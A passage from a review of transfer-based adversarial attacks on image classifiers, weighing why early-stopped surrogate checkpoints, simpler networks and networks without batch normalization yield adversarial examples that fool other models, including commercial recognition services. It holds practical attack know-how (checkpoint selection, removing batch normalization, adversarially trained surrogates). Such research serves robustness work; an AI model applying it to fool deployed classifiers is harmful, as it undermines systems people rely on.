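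None of the three checkpoint studies tested cosine decay. The nearest evidence comes from cyclic learning rates, which rise and fall repeatedly during training. Miller and Vosoughi trained a ResNet-18 surrogate this way and found that transfer followed the rate up and down. This suggests that the harm from training at a low rate is at least partly reversible by raising the rate again. A cosine schedule resembles the falling half of one cycle, so its final checkpoint may well be a poor surrogate too. It is unknown where the best checkpoint would lie or how much better than the last one it would be.

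The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also seems to matter. Most of the surrogates were trained using SGD with momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each update. Miller and Vosoughi found that the checkpoint effect persisted without momentum but was weaker with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. They suggest that the effect is weak with such optimizers because it depends on changes to a single learning rate shared by all weights.

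Their comparison may understate the effect for Adam, however. They treated the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss as the fully trained surrogate, and this came at epoch 27 with Adam and at epoch 87 with SGD without momentum. The "fully trained" Adam surrogate was therefore itself an early checkpoint, which could shrink the gap even if later epochs transferred much worse. This matters for vision transformers, which are usually trained with a variant of Adam and a learning rate that warms up and then decays smoothly.

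A difference in schedules also complicates the 2020 finding that the effect disappears in adversarially trained networks. Miller and Vosoughi trained those networks for 45 epochs with cyclic learning rates, but trained their ordinary surrogates for 90 epochs with step decay. The peak could be missing because of the adversarial training, the schedule or both. Adversarially training a surrogate with step decay would show which.

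### Choosing a checkpoint without the target

Knowing that the peak follows a drop narrows the search but does not finish it. On ImageNet, for instance, the attacker still has to choose between two drops. Gubri and colleagues chose their checkpoint as follows:

1. Train the surrogate and save a checkpoint at every epoch.
2. Set aside 1,000 images that play no part in the final test.
3. Compute adversarial examples for these images on each checkpoint.
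4. Measure how often the examples fool a set of validation networks, which are separate from the test targets.
5. Keep the checkpoint with the highest average success rate.

This procedure selected epoch 54 on CIFAR-10 and epoch 66 on ImageNet. Both choices were based on a single random seed, so it might have selected a neighbouring epoch in another run.

The validation networks were different from the test targets but closely related to them. On CIFAR-10, the validation networks included VGG11 and VGG16, while the targets included VGG13 and VGG19. Both sets also contained a ResNet-50, trained independently for each. On ImageNet, both sets included two vision transformers. An attacker facing an unfamiliar kind of network could not choose such closely related validation networks, so the procedure might work less well in practice than in this study.

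There is some evidence that a checkpoint chosen on one set of networks will suit others. Miller and Vosoughi found that the best surrogate epoch was the same across targets for every attack except TAP. They concluded that an attacker could pick a checkpoint by testing candidates on other models. TAP's best epoch could also differ from that of the other attacks, so it is safer to test the candidates with the attack that will be used on the target.

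On ImageNet, epoch 66 is a compromise, because the best epoch for each convolutional target was 31, 35, 62 or 67. The difference in transfer success between epoch 66 and the best epoch may be trivial for a target that peaks at 67 but larger for one that peaks at 31.

### Why the test targets must stay out of the choice

In the transfer setting, an attacker can't choose a checkpoint by trying them all on the target and keeping the best one, though that would be simpler. With 150 checkpoints and 1,000 images, it would mean submitting 150,000 altered images to the target and recording its answers. Gubri and colleagues make the same point about tuning any setting of a surrogate against particular targets, which they compare to a query-based attack.

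The same problem arises in experiments where researchers own the targets. If they use the test targets to choose the best of 150 checkpoints, the result they report is for an attacker who has already received feedback from those targets.

Choosing the checkpoint on the test targets also inflates the result through chance. If five neighbouring checkpoints all have a true success rate of 70%, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the highest of the five measurements will be about 71.2% on average. The chosen checkpoint's expected rate on new images and targets is still 70%. The fully trained surrogate's result is not inflated in this way, because it has only one checkpoint.

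A bias of about 1 point is too small to explain the gain on CIFAR-10, but it would matter on ImageNet, where the whole gain for ResNet surrogates is 1 to 2 points. Choosing a different checkpoint for each target would inflate the average further, because each target would then contribute its own maximum, which is partly due to chance.

The 2023 version of the study allows a rough estimate of the actual bias on CIFAR-10. Gubri and colleagues report that epoch 53 was best on the test targets, with an average success rate of 70.5%, against 56.7% for full training, a gain of 13.9 points before rounding. Epoch 54, chosen on the validation networks, gained 13.6 points over full training in the main comparison. The two comparisons have slightly different baselines, so the gap between these gains is not a precise measure of the bias. It does suggest that choosing the checkpoint on the validation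 networks instead of the test targets barely lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10, as one would expect when all the targets peak within five epochs of one another.

Competing methods need equally careful tuning. Zhao and colleagues tested five attacks that average gradients over several randomly altered copies of an image. Earlier comparisons had allowed some of these attacks more copies than others. When every attack had the same number, DI, the earliest of the five, beat the other four. Early stopping can gain a similar advantage if its checkpoint is chosen by searching over many while a rival method runs with its default settings.

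### What stopping early costs

An attacker who knows when to stop training saves computation. Gubri and colleagues put the computation for CIFAR-10 at 0.36 of a full run, which is 54 epochs out of 150. Their ImageNet figure, 0.77, is slightly higher than the 0.73 that 66 epochs out of 90 would give. All the other surrogate-training methods in their comparison need at least as much computation as a full run, and some need several times more.

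Searching for the best checkpoint can cancel the compute saved by stopping training early. On CIFAR-10, training on 50,000 images for 150 epochs takes 7.5 million passes, counting a forward and backward pass together as one. Scoring all 150 checkpoints on 1,000 images with the default 50-step attack takes another 7.5 million. Because the attacker must finish training to have every checkpoint, a complete search brings the total to about two full runs, compared with 0.36 of a run for training only as far as the best checkpoint.

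On ImageNet, the same search takes relatively little compute compared with training because the training set is so much larger. Scoring 90 checkpoints takes 4.5 million passes, about 4% of the 115 million for training. The attacker also needs validation networks. Trained ImageNet networks are easy to download, but training a set of them from scratch would take far more compute than training the surrogate.

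Because the peak comes soon after the learning-rate drop, an attacker could search for it with less computation. On CIFAR-10, training for 55 epochs and scoring only the five checkpoints from 51 to 55 would take about 40% of the computation of a full run, including the search but not the validation networks. Gubri and colleagues called the stopping criterion "error-prone" in 2023, and an attacker who stops just before the drop misses the peak.

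## The simplicity explanation: an undertrained network fits the data less closely

A drop in the learning rate determines when the peak occurs, but does not by itself explain why a network becomes a worse surrogate with further training. Miller and Vosoughi proposed that the network becomes too complex.

Under the simplicity explanation, a good surrogate's decision boundary, where the predicted label changes from one class to another, must both generalize and be simple. A boundary that generalizes lies close to the boundary of any other network that has learned the same classes. A complicated boundary creates local maxima in the surrogate's loss, at altered images where this network's loss is high but other networks' is not. An attack that increases the surrogate's loss step by step can end at one of these images and fail to fool other networks. Stopping training early should leave the surrogate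 with fewer of these maxima.

The fully trained surrogate had the lowest held-out loss, so what it learned late in training helped it with new images and was not ordinary overfitting. The simplicity explanation therefore requires these late details to be useful but to differ from one network to the next. That is plausible if there are many good ways to separate the difficult images and a network's random starting weights determine which one it learns.

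### From the surrogate's gradient to the target's loss

Miller and Vosoughi's argument draws on Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, who measured transfer by the target's loss on the altered image. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image and $\hat{g}$ the gradient of the surrogate's loss. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the target's loss is approximately linear:

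$$J(x+\delta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \delta^{\top} g$$

The attacker cannot see $g$ and uses $\hat{g}$ instead. If the perturbation may have a total length of at most $\epsilon$, the best choice on the surrogate is to move the full distance along $\hat{g}$:

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \frac{\hat{g}}{\lVert \hat{g} \rVert_2}$$

Substituting this into the first formula gives the increase in the target's loss:

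$$\Delta J \approx \epsilon \, \frac{\hat{g}^{\top} g}{\lVert \hat{g} \rVert_2} = \epsilon \cdot \underbrace{\lVert g \rVert_2}_{S} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{\hat{g}^{\top} g}{\lVert \hat{g} \rVert_2 \lVert g \rVert_2}}_{R} \leq \epsilon S$$

$S$ is the size of the target's gradient, which limits the damage an attack can do. $R$ is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients, and determines how much of that maximum damage the attacker achieves. It equals 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

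With a per-pixel budget, as in BIM, the perturbation instead changes each pixel by the full $\epsilon$, in the direction given by the sign of $\hat{g}$, and the upper bound becomes $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values in $g$.

For an image with only two pixel values, a target gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so a perturbation of length $\epsilon = 0.1$ can raise the loss by at most 0.5. A surrogate with gradient (4, 3) gives the perturbation (0.08, 0.06), which raises the target's loss by 0.08 × 3 + 0.06 × 4 = 0.48. The last row of the table shows the result when the second component of the surrogate's gradient has the wrong sign.

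| Gradient used | Alignment $R$ | Loss increase, fixed length | Loss increase, sign step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the target's own | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

The length of the surrogate's gradient doesn't affect the perturbation, so (40, 30) would give the same one as (4, 3). When two checkpoints attack the same target on the same images, $S$ is also the same for both. Under the linear approximation, an early checkpoint can therefore do better than a later one only because of its gradient's direction.

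The third measure, the variability of the loss landscape, does not appear in this bound. Demontis and colleagues argue for it separately. They imagine training the surrogate many times on different samples of data and define $V$ as the variance of its loss $\hat{J}$ at a given image:

$$V(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\hat{J}(x,y)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_D\left[\hat{J}(x,y)\right]^2$$

If three such surrogates have losses of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 on an image, $V$ is about 0.03. If the losses are 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8, it is about 0.43. When $V$ is high, the loss peaks that an attack climbs depend heavily on which sample the surrogate was trained on, and the target's peaks may be elsewhere.

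Applying $V$ to checkpoints requires an adjustment, because the surrogate and target in the checkpoint studies are trained on the same images and could share any details that depend only on the training set. For the explanation to hold, late training would have to make the loss more sensitive to other chance factors, such as the starting weights and batch order.

### Simpler surrogates in small experiments

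Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten eights and nines. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, and repeated the experiment ten times. They compared weakly and strongly regularized versions of each type of classifier. Regularization is any penalty or limit that discourages a close fit to the training data. Their neural networks had two hidden layers of 50 units and were regularized with weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero throughout training.

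The strongly regularized surrogates transferred better on average for every type of classifier, and the differences were statistically significant. Surrogates with a lower $V$ also tended to transfer better. Gradient alignment correlated with the ratio of the error an attacker causes through the surrogate to the error they cause by attacking the target directly. A second experiment, on Android malware, confirmed the main findings.

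This is good evidence that a closer fit can make a worse surrogate, at least in small models. However, the comparison is between finished models with different amounts of regularization, so it supports early stopping only by analogy. Demontis and colleagues also warn against comparing complexity across learning algorithms, because each algorithm controls complexity differently.

### Alignment and curvature during training

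Miller and Vosoughi measured two related quantities at successive checkpoints. The first was gradient alignment on unaltered test images. For all 25 pairs of surrogate and target, alignment was higher at checkpoints that transferred better, with correlation strengths between 0.53 and 0.99. Alignment and transfer both rose sharply after the learning rate dropped at epoch 30. In many pairs, however, transfer fell after the best epochs but alignment did not fall appreciably. Alignment at the original image therefore explains the rise in transfer better than the decline.

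An attack with many steps leaves the original image behind, which may be where the decline comes from. If the surrogate's gradient changes direction quickly as the image changes, two networks can agree at the first step and disagree by the tenth. Miller and Vosoughi's second quantity, the curvature of the loss, captures this: it measures how much the gradient changes when the image moves a short distance. (Sharpness, by contrast, concerns changes to the weights.)

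In all five architectures, curvature was lower at the best epoch for transfer than at the end of training. In four of them, it also had a local minimum at that epoch. The exception was MobileNetV2, where the checkpoint effect is weakest. Its transfer followed gradient alignment very closely, with correlations of at least 0.95 in absolute value.

Miller and Vosoughi also checked whether high curvature meant more local maxima. If so, MI-FGSM should gain most over BIM on the most curved checkpoints, because its momentum helps it escape local maxima. They found this pattern for every surrogate, with an average correlation of 0.86. Part of this pattern could be a ceiling effect, however, because BIM's success rate on the best ResNet-18 checkpoints is already nearly perfect, so momentum can add little there regardless of the shape of the loss.

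A regression on alignment, curvature and the surrogate's architecture explained 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy under attack. Both alignment and curvature were highly significant, but neighbouring checkpoints of one network are so alike that the usual significance tests overstate the evidence. The experiment also did not vary curvature while holding everything else fixed, so a third factor could drive both curvature and transfer.

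### Networks learn simple functions first

The simplicity explanation also depends on the network's function becoming more complex during training. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, tested this by measuring how much of a network's performance a simpler classifier could explain. They used two-class tasks, such as distinguishing animals from objects in CIFAR-10.

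They used mutual information, written $I(F;Y)$, which is the amount that the network's prediction $F$ reveals about the true label $Y$. It is zero for a network that guesses at random and rises with accuracy. If $L$ is the prediction of a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values, the part of the network's performance that $L$ explains is

$$\mu_Y(F; L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L)$$

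The last term is the information the network's prediction adds about the label once the linear classifier's prediction is known. If it is zero, the linear classifier explains all of the network's success.

Early in training, a linear classifier explained nearly everything the networks had learned. In a task that separated the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, the best linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance when the network first matched its accuracy. A random classifier of equal accuracy would have explained only 31%, so equal accuracy alone did not account for the overlap. As training went on, the network improved in ways that the linear classifier could not explain, but it kept what the two had in common.

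*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* also went beyond linear classifiers. It trained an 18-layer ResNet on the same task and measured how much of its performance could be explained by convolutional networks of 2, 4 and 6 layers. Each smaller network explained most of the ResNet's performance up to some point in training, after which the explained part no longer rose as fast as the ResNet's performance. These stages were less distinct for the 4-layer and 6-layer networks, but the 6-layer network still explained 72% of the performance at the end of its stage, compared with 40% for a random classifier of equal accuracy.

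These results make it plausible that an early checkpoint is a simpler function than the final network. The final network retains the simple part, so the decline in transfer would have to come from the finer structure added later, not from forgetting. That structure changes the gradient an attack follows, even on images whose predicted label stays the same.

The link to surrogates is still loose. The linear stage covers only the first part of training, and a CIFAR-10 surrogate at epoch 54 is almost certainly well past it. Nakkiran and colleagues also caution that a network can agree with a linear classifier without having a linear decision boundary. The boundary may be very complex even during the linear stage, and transfer attacks depend on it.

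They do not settle which measure of complexity is right. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) proposes a formal measure of how far a function builds on simpler parts, and proves that training learns such functions in sequence in a restricted class of two-layer networks. The results apply to idealized random inputs, not photographs.

### What the sudden peak does to the explanation

The simplicity explanation is consistent with the smooth decline in transfer after the peak, but not with the rise just before it. If transfer declined because the network fitted its data more closely, it should fall smoothly once the network had learned the basic classes. But a checkpoint from shortly before the learning-rate drop is a worse surrogate than one from a few epochs after it, even though the earlier checkpoint fits the data less closely.

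Miller and Vosoughi's account is compatible with this because it requires generalization as well as simplicity. They suggest that the drop improves transfer by letting the network settle into a better solution, and that the network then overfits to its immediate surroundings in the loss landscape, which makes transfer worse. The dip in curvature at the best epoch is also consistent with their account, because by that measure the network becomes simpler after the drop, even as it fits the training data better.

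The moving peak is harder to reconcile with a steady growth in complexity. If each epoch added detail specific to one network, the surrogate that Gubri and colleagues trained at the high learning rate for 125 epochs should have peaked lower than the one they trained at that rate for 50. It did not, so harmful detail must build up mainly at low learning rates.

Transfer also recovers under cyclic learning rates, which raises the same difficulty. A higher rate may erase fine details that the network had fit at a low rate. Complexity could then still be what harms transfer, but it would depend on the learning rate, which would make this explanation similar to the one based on the loss surface.

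### Other ways to simplify a surrogate

If early checkpoints are good surrogates because they are simple, simplifying the network in other ways should also help. The attacks by Mao and colleagues on commercial image-recognition services partly test this. They generated 36,000 adversarial examples for each of two tasks, using ResNet surrogates with 18, 34 and 50 layers. They counted a network as more complex if it had more layers and parameters.

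In object classification, depth made no detectable difference. The three surrogates' average success rates against the services were within about 0.2 percentage points of one another. In gender classification, the simplest network had an advantage of about 2 points over ResNet-50.

In further experiments on object classification, surrogates of medium depth transferred best. Against the services, VGG-16 did almost 8 points better than VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 did no better than VGG-11. When the target was a VGG-16 on the researchers' own computers, ResNet-34 transferred better than both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. However, the VGG surrogates were ready-made pretrained networks, so VGG-16's lead could come from a peculiarity of that one set of weights.

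Mao and colleagues conclude that simpler surrogates are not always better, contrary to the rule "the simpler, the better". Their finding is weaker evidence against the theory of Demontis and colleagues, which concerns how variable the surrogate's loss is, because a deeper network does not necessarily have a more variable loss. Mao and colleagues did not measure this variability because it would have taken too much computation for such large networks. They present their finding as a complement to that of Demontis and colleagues. A surrogate must also be complex enough for its task. The small neural network that Demontis and colleagues used reached only about 15% accuracy on the ten-class object task.

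Two of their other results fit the simplicity explanation better. Pretraining made the object-classification surrogates about 5% more accurate, but untargeted attacks from them succeeded about 2 points less often, so higher accuracy can come with worse transfer here, as it does late in training. The one-step attack also succeeded about 7 points more often than its ten-step version, as one would expect if extra steps move the image towards maxima that only the surrogate has.

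Neither result involves checkpoints of a single network. Demontis and colleagues simplified their neural networks through weight decay, so varying it on a modern surrogate would be a closer test. However, weight decay can also alter the loss surface, so its effect belongs with the evidence on flatness.

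## First learned, most robust: the feature explanation and batch normalization

Another explanation of the checkpoint effect concerns which image patterns, or features, a network relies on. Benz and colleagues proposed it in 2021 alongside their curve of transfer by epoch. They argue that a network first learns mainly robust features, which a small perturbation cannot reverse, and learns non-robust features later. They also argue that robust features transfer better between networks. An early checkpoint would then be a good surrogate because an attack on it disturbs features that the target also uses.

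This account needs separate evidence that networks learn robust features first and that those features are more widely shared across networks, because either claim could be true without the other.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

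$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \geq \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ from the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \geq \gamma$$

Here $\inf$ is the lowest value the attacker can reach on that image. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \geq 0$.

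Suppose a feature that responds to an animal's outline has an average $y \cdot f(x)$ of 0.8, and an attacker can lower this value by at most 0.3 on any image. The worst-case average is at least 0.5, so the feature is robust. A feature that responds to fine texture might average 0.5, while the attacker can lower it by 1.2 on every image. Its worst-case average is −0.7, so on average it points to the wrong class on altered images.

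Robustness is relative to a perturbation budget. Gubri and colleagues note that features robust to one budget remain vulnerable to a larger one, or to perturbations measured differently. The explanation depends on this because an attacker could not exploit features that no perturbation can reverse. The "robust" features of an early checkpoint must therefore be robust only by comparison with what the network learns later.

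The ordinary training loss does not favor robust features. It falls whenever the network uses a feature that predicts the label, even if a small perturbation could reverse that feature.

### Four altered training sets

Ilyas and colleagues could not list a network's features directly, so they altered the training images to change which features were useful. They made four new training sets this way, and later studies of early stopping reuse them.

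The robust set, $D_R$, starts from an adversarially trained network. Let $g(x)$ be the activations in the network's last layer before the output. For each training image $x$, the procedure picks another image at random and changes it by gradient descent until the network represents it almost as it represents $x$:

$$\min_{x_r} \lVert g(x_r) - g(x) \rVert_2$$

The result, $x_r$, is given the label of $x$. The starting image was chosen without regard to that label, so whatever remains of it should not help predict the label. Only features that the robust network uses should remain useful. An ordinary network trained on $D_R$ classified normal test images well and kept a good part of its accuracy under attack, although its training included no adversarial examples.

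$D_{NR}$ is made the same way but with an ordinarily trained network. Networks trained on this set did well on clean images but had almost no robustness. The name, short for "non-robust", is slightly misleading. Benz and colleagues point out that nothing limits how far the procedure may change the starting image, so $D_{NR}$ contains both robust and non-robust features.

The other two sets, $D_{rand}$ and $D_{det}$, do limit how much each image changes. For each image, the procedure picks a target class $t$, adds a small adversarial perturbation that makes an ordinary network classify the image as $t$, and then labels it $t$. To a person, the images look wrongly labelled. The target class is random in $D_{rand}$, while in $D_{det}$ it depends on the original class (for example, it is always the next class in the list), so the visible content consistently points to a class other than the label.

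| Training set | Features that predict the assigned label | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Robust and non-robust | 95.3% |
| $D_R$ | Mainly robust | Good, and partly kept under attack |
| $D_{NR}$ | Both, as an ordinary network uses them | Good, but almost none under attack |
| $D_{rand}$ | Almost only non-robust | 63.3% |
| $D_{det}$ | Non-robust, plus robust features of the wrong class | 43.7% |

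Random guessing would give 10%. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that robust information leaking into the perturbations could account for a little of the $D_{rand}$ figure. Such leakage can't explain the $D_{det}$ result, because the network learns to associate the robust features in that set with the wrong class for every image, which can only lower its test accuracy. The networks must have learned something from the barely visible perturbations that is also present in unaltered photographs.

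### Do non-robust features help transfer or hurt it?

Ilyas and colleagues used non-robust features to explain why adversarial examples transfer. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses such a feature in one network should also reverse it in the other. To test this, they made a $D_{det}$ set with a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. Adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 more often fooled the architectures that learned more from the set, as measured on normal test images.

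This is hard to reconcile with the explanation of early stopping. If shared non-robust features make examples transfer, we might expect a network to become a better surrogate as it learns more of them during training, but Benz and colleagues' explanation requires it to become a worse one. The two positions are compatible only if the non-robust features learned late in training are less widely shared than those learned earlier, and the definitions above do not imply that.

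Two other manuscripts from 2021 support the feature explanation, and their titles state their main claims: Nitin's *SGD on Neural Networks learns Robust Features before Non-Robust* and Zhang and colleagues' *Early Stop And Adversarial Training Yield Better surrogate Model*. In their subtitle, Zhang and colleagues attribute poorer transfer to "very non-robust" features. This suggests a way to resolve the conflict with Ilyas and colleagues: mildly non-robust features could be shared between models and easy to attack, while only the most non-robust ones make a surrogate's attacks transfer poorly.

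Gubri and colleagues list no journal or conference for either manuscript, whereas the study by Benz and colleagues appeared at ICCV, a major computer-vision conference. The three works are also not fully independent, because Benz and Chaoning Zhang are authors of two of them.

Late training could also reduce transfer by creating more blind spots specific to one set of weights, even if the balance of robust and non-robust features stayed the same. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that exploit such a blind spot instead of a pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these examples exist, citing Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that did not transfer and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them.

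### Gradient similarity under input noise

To show that the balance does shift, Benz and colleagues needed a measure of it. Accuracy under attack would not do, because it also rises as the network gets better at the task. They wanted a quantity that reflects only how robust the learned features are, and chose local input gradient similarity, or LIGS:

$$\mathrm{LIGS} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\nu}\left[\frac{\nabla_x J(x,y) \cdot \nabla_x J(x+\nu,y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x,y) \rVert \; \lVert \nabla_x J(x+\nu,y) \rVert}\right]$$

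Here $\nu$ is random noise added to the image, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 levels out of 255. LIGS is the average cosine similarity between the gradients at the image and at its noisy copy. It involves only one network, unlike the gradient alignment that Miller and Vosoughi measured.

Take three images with two pixel values each:

| Gradient at the image | Gradient after noise | Cosine |
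|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 1 |
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 0.8 |
| (1, 2) | (2, −1) | 0 |

LIGS is 0.6 for these three images. In the first row, the gradient doubles in length but keeps its direction, which does not count as a change.

Benz and colleagues tracked LIGS while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It fell as ordinary training went on but stayed close to 1 throughout adversarial training. They saw the same downward trend when they replaced the random noise with adversarial perturbations. On the altered datasets, LIGS was above 0.9 for a network trained on $D_R$, very low by the end of training for one trained on $D_{rand}$, and in between for $D_{NR}$. Adding a term to the training loss that rewarded high LIGS made the network much more accurate under attack and hardly changed its accuracy on clean images.

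LIGS is therefore clearly related to robustness. It is less certain that its fall shows a shift from robust to non-robust features, because the formula doesn't refer to features. In a linear classifier with two classes, for example, the loss gradient always lies along the same line as the weights, and noise too small to change the true label never reverses it. LIGS is then exactly 1, even if all the classifier's accuracy comes from faint pixel differences that a tiny perturbation could reverse. High LIGS means that the gradient's direction is stable around each image, which is possible with either kind of feature.

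LIGS is also a similar measure to the curvature that Miller and Vosoughi measured for the simplicity explanation. Its fall during training repeats their finding with a different formula, so it supports the simplicity and feature explanations about equally.

Another approach is to derive the features mathematically. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two images, computed from the network's gradients with respect to its weights. The kernel's predictions split into components that can each be tested for usefulness and robustness. Some components are robust and others are useful but non-robust, so Ilyas and colleagues' distinction between robust and non-robust features has a concrete counterpart in this setting.

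### Images whose features disagree

The most direct evidence about the order of learning comes from a dataset that Benz and colleagues built for the purpose. In ordinary photographs, the robust and non-robust features point to the same class, so accuracy cannot reveal which kind the network is using. They made images in which the two kinds disagree:

1. Take an image from $D_R$, which has mainly robust features, of class $t+1$.
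2. Add a small adversarial perturbation that makes an ordinary network see class $t$.
3. Label the result $t$.

In CIFAR-10, "ship" comes directly after "horse" in the list of classes, so one of the new images might look like a ship, carry the faint non-robust pattern of a horse, and have the label "horse". A network that learns from the visible shape will later classify normal pictures of ships as "horse", while one that learns from the faint pattern will classify normal pictures of horses correctly. A network's predictions on normal images therefore show which features it has learned.

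With batch normalization, accuracy on the robust features rose quickly in the first few epochs, peaked at around 80%, and then fell sharply. Accuracy on the non-robust features climbed slowly and eventually overtook it. Benz and colleagues saw a similar pattern on $D_{det}$, but preferred the new dataset because its starting images have few non-robust features.

This is good evidence that the network learned robust features first on these images. Benz and colleagues also conclude that it later forgot most of them, which is harder to establish. The network gives each test image one label, so the two accuracies cannot add up to more than 100%. If 60% of its labels follow the non-robust features, at most 40% can follow the robust ones, even if the network still detects every robust feature it learned. The non-robust features may just have had more influence on the label. In ordinary photographs,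 both kinds of feature indicate the same label, so learning non-robust features would not override the robust ones in the same way.

The timing also differs from that of the transfer peak. Benz and colleagues trained on this dataset for 150 epochs and divided the learning rate by 10 at epochs 50 and 100, the same schedule as in the main CIFAR-10 experiment on early stopping. The robust features had the most influence in the first few epochs, whereas transfer in the CIFAR-10 experiment peaked just after epoch 50. The two experiments used different images, so the curves need not line up exactly, but a gap of more than 40 epochs needs an explanation.

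### What batch normalization changes

Benz and colleagues set out to study BN, and their findings about the order of learning were partly a by-product. They trained the same architectures with and without BN layers and attacked each network directly. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of BIM, with perturbations of total length 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale.

| Network | Clean accuracy without BN | Clean accuracy with BN | Under attack without BN | Under attack with BN |
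|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 91.9% | 93.7% | 34.0% | 28.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 95.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 71.6% | 73.4% | 15.6% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 71.6% | 76.5% | 28.0% | 19.5% |

BN made every network more accurate on clean images and less accurate under attack. Benz and colleagues infer that the features BN helps a network learn are mostly non-robust. Three other kinds of normalization, which compute the mean and variance within a single image, also made the networks more vulnerable, so computing them across a batch does not seem to be the cause.

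BN also lowered LIGS throughout ordinary training. This is unlikely to be a side effect of higher accuracy, because ResNets initialized with Fixup, which lets them train well without BN, reached almost the same clean accuracy as networks with BN and kept a higher LIGS. In adversarial training, which discourages the use of non-robust features, BN made no difference to LIGS or to accuracy under attack.

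The altered datasets gave the most extreme results. On $D_{rand}$, where non-robust features are almost the only ones that predict the label, a ResNet-18 without BN never exceeded the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. The same network with BN stayed at 10% for about 25 epochs before it began to learn. On the images with conflicting features, the network without BN relied only on the robust features throughout training.

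Benz and colleagues call BN "crucial" for learning non-robust features. This seems too strong as a general claim, because their networks without BN are still very easy to attack. The ImageNet VGG16 without BN dropped from 71.6% to 15.6% accuracy under a small perturbation, so much of what it had learned was fragile. The failure on $D_{rand}$ may partly reflect how hard it is to train any network on weak signals without normalization. A safer conclusion is that BN makes non-robust features easier to learn, and that a network without it relies on them less when robust features are available.

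LIGS rose on $D_{rand}$ during those first 25 epochs, before the network with BN had learned to classify anything. Benz and colleagues suggest that the network was learning features that were "robust yet hardly useful". It is equally possible that the network had learned no features of the data and its loss had a steady slope anyway, which is another reason to be cautious about treating LIGS as a measure of features.

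### Surrogates without batch normalization

If BN pushes a network towards non-robust features, and robust features transfer better, then removing BN should make a better surrogate. Benz and colleagues tested this with BIM against six targets on each dataset. Three of the averages they report include a target with the surrogate's own architecture, which raises the values in both columns. The last two columns below exclude that target.

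| Surrogate | With BN, all six targets | Without BN, all six targets | With BN, other architectures | Without BN, other architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 74.2% | 90.3% | 69.1% | 88.7% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 51.3% | 64.5% | 41.6% | 57.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 77.4% | 89.1% | 72.8% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 71.4% | 89.6% | 71.4% | 89.6% |

The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has the same figures in both pairs of columns because none of its targets was another ResNet-18, although one was a ResNet-50. Leaving out targets with the surrogate's own architecture increases the benefit of removing BN, from about 16 percentage points to almost 20 for the ImageNet ResNet-50. With BN, adversarial examples from that surrogate succeeded 100% of the time against its own architecture, which suggests that the target was the surrogate itself and that the figure doesn't measure transfer.

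The largest gain was against Inception v3, where success with the ResNet-50 surrogate rose from 34.2% to 72.1%. The advantage also held for three refinements of BIM. With momentum, for instance, the ResNet-50 surrogate's average success over six targets rose from 82.9% to 92.2%.

These gains on ImageNet are far larger than the 1 to 2 points that Gubri and colleagues got by stopping a ResNet early, though the two studies used different targets, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, if both methods work by leaving the surrogate with a larger share of robust features, early stopping on ImageNet must change that share much less than removing BN does.

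In their supplementary material, Benz and colleagues report that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with BN is an even better surrogate. Its adversarial examples fooled the ImageNet targets 97.5% of the time on average and Inception v3 96.5% of the time. Adversarial training is the most reliable way to make a network use robust features, so this result fits the idea that many networks share these features. But adversarial training also smooths the loss around each image, which alone could help an attack with many steps.

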